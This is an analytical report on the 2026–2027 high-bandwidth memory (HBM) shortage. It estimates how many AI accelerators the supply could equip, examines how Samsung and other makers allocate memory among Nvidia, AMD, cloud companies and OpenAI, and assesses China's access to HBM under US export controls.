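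Memory makes up a smaller share of spending on a whole data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that all memory, including conventional DRAM, will account for about 30% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2024. That is well below TrendForce's figure of 47% and adds to the doubts about TrendForce's 68% for 2027.

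### How many accelerators the HBM of 2027 could equip

TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. Its forecast doesn't give total shipments, but they can be roughly estimated from revenue. Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix, and an 18% market share for Micron, imply total HBM revenue of about $16 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $20 billion in the third. If the average of those two quarters held all year, 2026 revenue would be $72 billion.

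At an assumed price of $2 per gigabit, $72 billion buys 4.5 billion gigabytes. The assumed price is half the $4 used above for HBM4, in line with KB's forecast for 2027. Growth of 50% to 60% would raise the total to between 6.8 and 7.2 billion gigabytes in 2027.

| Memory per accelerator | Accelerators that 2027's HBM would allow |
|---|---|
| 192 GB | 35 to 38 million |
| 256 GB | 27 to 28 million |
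| 288 GB | 24 to 25 million |
| 1 TB | about 7 million |

If the average price in 2026 was $2.50 instead of $2, all these numbers would fall by a fifth. They are also correct only if all the HBM goes into new accelerators of one kind, with none lost in packaging or held in stock. Even so, the amount of memory in each accelerator affects the total number of accelerators more than whether supply grows by 50% or 60%. UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of all HBM in 2027, which on these figures would be enough for about 10 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each.

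### Other ways to save HBM

Designers can move some data to cheaper memory. Vera Rubin has modules of low-power DRAM, called SOCAMM, alongside its GPUs, and these can hold data that the GPUs don't need at every step. This saves wafer area as well as money. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as conventional DRAM, replacing 96 of an accelerator's 288 gigabytes of HBM with conventional DRAM would cut the wafer area for its memory by 22%. The same wafers could then supply 29% more accelerators, each with the same total memory as before.

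Low-power DRAM is scarce too. TrendForce reports that Nvidia, expecting that shortage to last through 2027, halved the SOCAMM capacity of its next Vera Rubin modules. Cloud companies and server makers had already reduced the DRAM in their ordinary servers in the first half of 2026. GDDR, the memory used on graphics cards, doesn't need the difficult stacking that HBM does, but it also uses DRAM wafers. It suits accelerators that only process prompts, because they need less bandwidth.

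Stacked, high-bandwidth flash memory would not use DRAM wafers. SK Hynix aims to complete a standard for it in January 2027, according to a ZDNet Korea headline listed with 장's article. Designers would still have to develop accelerators that use it, so it can hardly reduce demand for HBM in 2027.

Accelerators that keep their data in SRAM need little or no HBM, but if each chip held 500 megabytes, the 70-billion-weight model would need 280 chips for its weights alone. Such designs could add useful capacity for services that need very fast answers. On a large scale, they would compete for advanced logic wafers, which Epoch AI expects to become scarcer.

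### Whether HBM can keep up with computing capacity

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of 3.3-fold a year, but this is for the total capacity available since 2022, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

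If HBM shipments grow only 1.5- to 1.6-fold in 2027, designers will have to get 56% to 67% more computing power from each gigabyte to keep new computing power growing 2.5-fold. Without any improvement, the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to between 18 and 21 months.

An improvement of that size is plausible. Rubin has more computing power than the B300 with the same 288 gigabytes of HBM. Shorter stacks would also help. If half of 2027's HBM went into accelerators with a third less memory, the number of accelerators could grow 1.9- to 2-fold, and each would need only 25% to 33% more computing power than in 2026. The number of accelerators and the computing power of each can increase at the same time, as they did with Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and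 that their total computing power doubled.

HBM is more likely to slow the growth of inference (running finished models). Epoch AI's measure of inference capacity for AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Part of such growth can come from faster memory, since a stack in Rubin has about twice the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack.

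That gain will shrink as HBM4 replaces HBM3E. If the whole industry moved from twelve-layer HBM3E to eight-layer HBM4 in 2027, the total bandwidth of the HBM it ships would grow 4.5- to 4.8-fold. But Samsung already earns most of its HBM revenue from HBM4, and Nvidia will not receive eight-layer stacks in volume until about the second quarter of 2027, so the actual increase will be much smaller. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

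## Who gets the memory

Samsung announced in October 2026 that its 2027 HBM was sold out, but it has not named the buyers. The statement quoted in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026) mentions only "major customers". Outsiders have to infer the rest from buyers' announcements and press reports. Nvidia has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. AMD has a public agreement with Samsung that does not specify a volume. Cloud companies and AI developers get much of their HBM inside Nvidia's accelerators.

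### How a memory maker chooses

Allocation is a seller's decision about whom to supply when customers want more than it can deliver at the agreed price. HBM makers fix their prices a year ahead, so a buyer who arrives after that can't simply outbid the others. In a hypothetical case, a maker has 100 stacks and three customers who want 140 in total.

| Customer | Wants | Has under contract | Receives | Share of what it wants |
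|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 72 | 90% |
| B | 40 | 28 | 28 | 70% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the maker cut every customer's supply equally, each would receive 71%. But it honours its contracts first, so C gets nothing and the shortage hardly affects A.

Committing early is therefore the best protection, and prepaying makes the commitment more credible. The customer must also have qualified the product. Qualification takes engineers' time on both sides, so a maker has more reason to do it for a customer who will buy 10 million stacks than for one who will buy 50,000. These conditions all favour large, rich companies.

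Memory makers also have reasons not to sell all their memory to the largest customer. A supplier with only one important buyer is in a weak position once the shortage ends. Samsung can use scarce memory to win other business, especially for its foundry.

### What the main buyers have secured

The table separates statements by buyers or suppliers from reports by the press or analysts. No entry gives a volume of Samsung HBM for 2027.

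| Buyer | Confirmed by a party | Reported only |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supply commitments of $279 billion in July 2026; works with all three memory makers | Most of the $279 billion is for memory; SK Hynix was to supply about two-thirds of its HBM4 |
| AMD | Memorandum with Samsung on HBM4 for the MI455X accelerator | Sought more HBM in South Korea in October 2026 |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Nvidia has Vera Rubin orders from every major hyperscaler; Amazon is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs | Some cloud companies may use less HBM in their own chips |
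| OpenAI | Letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025; about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, existing and planned | It is designing its own chip |

### Nvidia

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive, which cites a securities filing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they had reached $390 billion by November. The same article gives a combined total of $540 billion for commitments to suppliers and customers, so the $390 billion very probably covers suppliers only.

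정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, attributes the July total mainly to long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, but gives no split among them. On NVIDIA's August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said the largest parts of the commitments fell in the first three years.

By a rough calculation, Nvidia's July commitments could cover about a fifth of the HBM market in 2027. If just over half of the $279 billion was for memory and Nvidia spread it evenly over three years, it would spend about $47 billion a year. The HBM market could be worth $216 billion to $230 billion in 2027, assuming it is worth $72 billion in 2026, shipments grow 50% to 60% and the average price doubles. Nvidia's real share is probably much higher, because it has added more than $100 billion in commitments since July, though some of the money buys low-power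 DRAM.

The split among Nvidia's suppliers is uncertain, because TrendForce's estimate of two-thirds for SK Hynix dates from January. Nvidia has since signed a multiyear memory technology agreement with SK Hynix, according to Verdict. It has also kept up its ties with Samsung, whose chief executive, Jun Young-hyun, met Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, in Seoul on 8 June. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reports that they discussed HBM4E samples that Nvidia already had and plans as far ahead as HBM5.

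In August Nvidia reportedly asked both Korean companies to raise the share of eight-layer stacks in their HBM4 deliveries for Vera Rubin. In *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, Wang (2026) explains the request as a way to balance heat, packaging yields and memory availability. Nvidia can ask its suppliers to change their product mix because of its size, but small buyers have to take what the suppliers already make.

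Even Nvidia can't get everything it wants. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts were high enough for revenue to double in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), but that supply limited growth to about 70%. Nvidia could therefore meet about 85% of the demand it saw (170 ÷ 200). SK Hynix, by contrast, said its customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply. Duplicate requests may explain much of this difference, but there would also be a gap if large buyers were better protected than small ones.

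It is not clear how much of Nvidia's shortfall comes from HBM. When an analyst asked Huang for the main constraint, he named land, power, buildings, cooling, labour and the supply chain, without singling out memory. Kress discussed memory mainly as a cost. Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November, so it either has found more supply or expects to charge more for what it has.

Revenue is also a poor guide to Nvidia's share of the world's HBM. If its use of HBM grew by 70% while total shipments grew by 55%, its share would rise by about a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%. But Nvidia plans to raise its prices in early 2027 and may put less memory in each accelerator, so its revenue could grow by 70% without an increase in its share.

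Nvidia can afford to pay more for memory because its gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was about 75% in the summer. Kress expected memory prices to push it down to 71% or 72% by the end of the fiscal year, before the company's own price increases took effect. The margin fell more slowly than she had forecast, to 74.8% in the quarter to October instead of 74%.

Nvidia also helps its suppliers expand. In November it announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more capacity in substrates, the small boards under chip packages. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is a sister company of Samsung Electronics and does not make HBM, so its agreement is not a memory contract.

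### AMD

AMD has the clearest public agreement with Samsung. Samsung (2026) announced on 18 March that the two companies had signed a memorandum of understanding to "align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X, AMD's next accelerator. "Primary" suggests that Samsung will be the largest supplier but not necessarily the only one. The announcement also covers DDR5 memory for AMD's server processors, and in it Samsung describes itself as AMD's primary HBM3E partner for the accelerators before the MI455X.

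A memorandum of understanding normally records an intention and leaves the purchase to a later contract. AMD's memorandum with Samsung, as announced, contains no volume, price or delivery year. AMD may have signed a firm order since, but the memorandum alone does not show that AMD has a fixed share of Samsung's 2027 supply.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung* reported on 8 October that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was visiting South Korea to secure more HBM, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. Three weeks later, Samsung said its price talks for 2027 were complete. Su may have won an extra allocation by then, or AMD may be one of the customers whose requests for more memory Samsung has not promised to meet.

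Each AMD accelerator uses twelve stacks of HBM, so a million accelerators take 12 million stacks. Samsung sold an estimated 4.5 million or so HBM4 stacks in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated earlier, and at that pace it would need eight months to supply them. Nvidia would need only 8 million stacks for a million Rubin GPUs. AMD's choice to use many slower stacks makes it more dependent on its suppliers when HBM is scarce.

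Samsung hoped its memory relationship with AMD would lead to foundry orders, Chosun Biz reported. According to the March announcement, the two companies will discuss having Samsung's foundry make future AMD products. Tom's Hardware interprets this as a trade of chip orders for HBM4 stacks, but neither company has confirmed such a condition. Samsung was also negotiating to make Nvidia's LP40, a future chip in the Groq line, according to Tech Times.

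Using memory to win foundry orders makes commercial sense for Samsung. Its memory business has more customers than it can serve, while analysts believe its foundry is still losing money. Promising memory to foundry customers costs Samsung little if it would have sold the stacks at a similar price anyway. But the most advanced part of its foundry is also nearly full, so Samsung can win large new orders this way only if it has somewhere to make the chips, such as its plant in Texas.

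### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Cloud companies get HBM by buying finished accelerators, mostly from Nvidia, and by designing their own chips, for which they or a partner must buy the memory. Google designs its own TPUs, but Broadcom supplies them, so a memory contract for TPUs could be in either company's name. Samsung's list of long-term customers is anonymous, so it doesn't show which of these companies have bought HBM directly, or how much.

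The purchases through Nvidia are better known. On the August call, Kress said every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin. She also announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in mid-2028. If all were Rubin GPUs with eight twelve-layer stacks, they would contain 16 million stacks, or 576 million gigabytes. Spread evenly over two years, the annual amount would be about 4% of the 7 billion gigabytes of HBM that might ship worldwide in 2027.

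Nvidia has to secure the HBM for those GPUs, but Amazon needs its own supply for its Trainium chips. If Nvidia has secured more memory than Amazon, Amazon may have to buy more Nvidia GPUs than it would like, even when its own chips are cheaper. The same applies to Google and Microsoft. A memory maker's allocation can therefore affect competition between accelerators as well as how many are built.

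Some cloud companies were considering using less HBM in the next generation of their own chips, according to an August TrendForce analysis reported in 华尔街见闻's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. TrendForce does not name the companies. It expects suppliers to keep the stronger position in price talks for 2027, which gives every accelerator designer a reason to use less HBM.

### OpenAI

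OpenAI announced on 1 October 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix had signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. The companies aimed for 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. A letter of intent, like AMD's memorandum, is usually signed before the binding terms are agreed.

The target was far larger than OpenAI's known accelerator needs. On its August 2026 call, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. It also said a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At that ratio, 12 gigawatts would support about 4.2 million GPUs, which would need 1.2 billion gigabytes of HBM at 288 gigabytes each.

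If each wafer provided 300 working dies of 3 gigabytes, or 900 gigabytes, then 900,000 wafers a month would provide 810 million gigabytes. At that rate, equipping all 12 gigawatts would take about six weeks.

Even if OpenAI replaced the accelerators in all 12 gigawatts of capacity every year, it would use only about an eighth of the 900,000-wafer target. Its servers also need conventional DRAM, and it may build far more later, but the target looks like an upper limit on its ambitions rather than a forecast of orders.

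Samsung didn't say in its October statement whether its letter had become a contract. OpenAI could be one of the ten customers with long-term agreements. It could also get most of its memory through Nvidia, and there is a good financial reason to expect that. Kress said the leading AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. A company in that position would struggle to make large prepayments for memory. Nvidia, which has invested nearly $50 billion in such labs, can make those prepayments and then help finance the finished systems.

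OpenAI would need a separate supply of memory for its own accelerators. On the same call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya mentioned that OpenAI was developing a chip called Jalapeño. If the chip uses HBM, OpenAI or a manufacturing partner will have to compete with Nvidia for stacks while OpenAI depends on Nvidia for most of its computing.

### Smaller companies and late buyers

Smaller cloud companies have done surprisingly well. In the three months to July, Nvidia's revenue from the customer group that includes neoclouds and industrial companies rose 25% from the previous quarter to $40 billion, while revenue from hyperscalers rose 13%. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

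These companies don't have to negotiate with Samsung, because their HBM comes with the GPUs. Nvidia has reason to supply them because they don't design competing chips. It guarantees some of them a minimum revenue so that lenders will finance their data centres. They rent capacity to small customers, but Kress said hyperscalers were also renting some of it to supplement their own.

A start-up that makes accelerators is in a harder position because its order is small and it has to qualify HBM for a chip that may not sell. It also has less room to absorb higher prices. In the next example, memory is half of each company's production costs, and its price doubles while the accelerator's price stays the same.

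| | Large maker | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Production costs before | 25 | 60 |
| Production costs after | 37.5 | 90 |
| Gross margin before | 75% | 40% |
| Gross margin after | 62.5% | 10% |

The large maker is still very profitable, while the start-up has almost nothing left to pay its engineers. The start-up can avoid the problem by using SRAM or low-power DRAM instead of high-bandwidth memory, or by working with a larger company. Groq, which built its chips around SRAM, became Nvidia's partner in 2025, and Nvidia now sells systems with Groq's chips.

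Late buyers have few alternatives. SK Hynix has also settled its 2027 volumes, and Micron has agreed on most of its own. A late buyer might get stacks that another customer can't take, but only if it has qualified the same product. Otherwise it can buy or rent finished accelerators. Waiting until 2028 may not help much, since Shaik reports that buyers have already reserved most of Samsung's memory capacity through 2029.

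The shortage has clearly reduced what some buyers get. Samsung's customers asked for more HBM than they had contracted, Nvidia expects to sell less than its customers want, and server makers and Nvidia have cut the amount of conventional DRAM in some products. None of this means that Samsung delivered less HBM than it had agreed to. Volume production of HBM4 at SK Hynix was late because of a fault in the product, not because of a decision to favour another customer. The reported cuts of 30% to 50% in DRAM supply apply to smaller buyers of ordinary memory.

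### What Samsung may sell to China

US law largely keeps Chinese companies out of this competition. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of HBM to China, including HBM made abroad with American technology. Samsung's factories use American equipment, so the rule covers its HBM.

The rule covers stacks whose memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Even if a standard HBM4 stack covered 150 square millimetres, its density would be 13.7 (2,048 ÷ 150), almost seven times the limit. HBM3E is also far above the limit. Samsung therefore can't sell current HBM to a Chinese accelerator maker without a US licence. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) describes the restrictions as still in force in December 2026.

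Samsung can still sell conventional DRAM and NAND to Chinese customers that are not under separate sanctions. Some HBM also reaches China inside finished accelerators, which have their own export rules. Nvidia said that H200 accelerators shipped there under US licences brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $890 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 accelerators. Each has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E, so they contained at most about 4 million gigabytes in total, less than 0.5% of the world's quarterly HBM output at the time.

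Chinese companies have also rented accelerators in other countries. That option is narrowing because the Commerce Department issued a rule in autumn 2026 to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the rule. The rule does not change what Samsung may ship, but it makes a domestic supply of HBM more valuable to China.

Even if the United States lifted its restrictions on HBM now, Chinese buyers would get little HBM from Samsung in 2027, because other customers have already bought the planned supply. Chinese buyers would have to persuade Samsung to make more or outbid other customers for its 2028 supply.

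### HBM made in China

CXMT, China's most advanced memory maker, has moved quickly from samples to limited production but has not reached large volumes. In late 2025 ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* placed it at HBM2, more than two generations behind the three leading makers. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) found in January that CXMT and a smaller company, JHICC, were still in early verification. CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM3 during 2026 and had reportedly sent samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. That schedule slipped, and Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, expected the delay to hold back Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers for a time.

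CXMT had produced HBM3E by October 2026. EconoTimes reports that it sent engineering samples to Cambricon and to T-Head, Alibaba's chip business, and that its yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If those yields refer to the same stage of production and everything else is equal, CXMT has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much silicon as SK Hynix for each working product. The Investor reports that CXMT has not disclosed whether any customer has qualified its HBM3E.

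Estimates of how far CXMT lags depend on what they compare. The Investor cites a report by The Information that puts the gap at three to five years. CXMT's limited production started about two and a half years after SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024. The longer estimate makes sense if it measures how long CXMT will need to match the leaders' yield and volume while they move on to HBM4 and HBM4E.

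Equipment is one reason for the gap. CXMT can't buy EUV machines, which print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each added step can introduce a fault. CXMT can still make good memory this way, but at a higher cost.

Huawei's position is harder to judge. It has designed two kinds of memory, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, for its Ascend 950 accelerators. In September 2025 it announced that the version with HiBL would have 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and that the version with HiZQ would have 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second. The faster version has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin and about a fifth of its bandwidth.

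Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, and that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Huawei may have designed the stacks and bought the DRAM dies from someone else. The dies could come from a Chinese factory, which can keep producing them, or from old stock, which will run out.

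### How far memory limits Chinese accelerators

In February, an article reposted on the forum SemiWiki (2026) said that HBM limited Huawei's output more than processors did, and that the company had relied on Samsung HBM it had stockpiled before the export controls. Wccftech's *China CXMT ships out pivotal HBM3 samples to Huawei* also describes Chinese companies as dependent on such stocks. Both accounts predate CXMT's HBM3E samples and Downing's report on Huawei's own memory.

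An invented example shows how much the answer depends on yield. Suppose CXMT used 10,000 wafers a month for HBM3E, with 500 dies on each, and Chinese companies built accelerators with eight stacks of eight layers each.

| Dies that end up in working stacks | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 188,000 |
| 30% | 281,000 |
| 70% | 656,000 |

The world's HBM could equip 35 to 38 million accelerators in 2027. At CXMT's reported yield, its HBM could equip less than 1% of that number, assuming the same amount of memory in each. CXMT could double its HBM output by doubling either its HBM wafers or its yield. It could take wafers from its growing DRAM business, which had 7% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 by Counterpoint's estimate, but it would then have less conventional DRAM to sell at very high prices.

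Any precise estimate is doubtful, partly because outsiders don't know how much of the old stock is left or who makes Huawei's memory. Chinese foundries also have trouble making advanced processors, and if they fall short, extra HBM won't lead to more accelerators. Designers can use less HBM or slower memory, as Huawei does with HiBL, so a shortage may reduce the performance of each accelerator more than the number built. Memory is very probably a serious limit on China's output of powerful accelerators in late 2026, but it is much less certain whether it limits output more than the supply of processors does.
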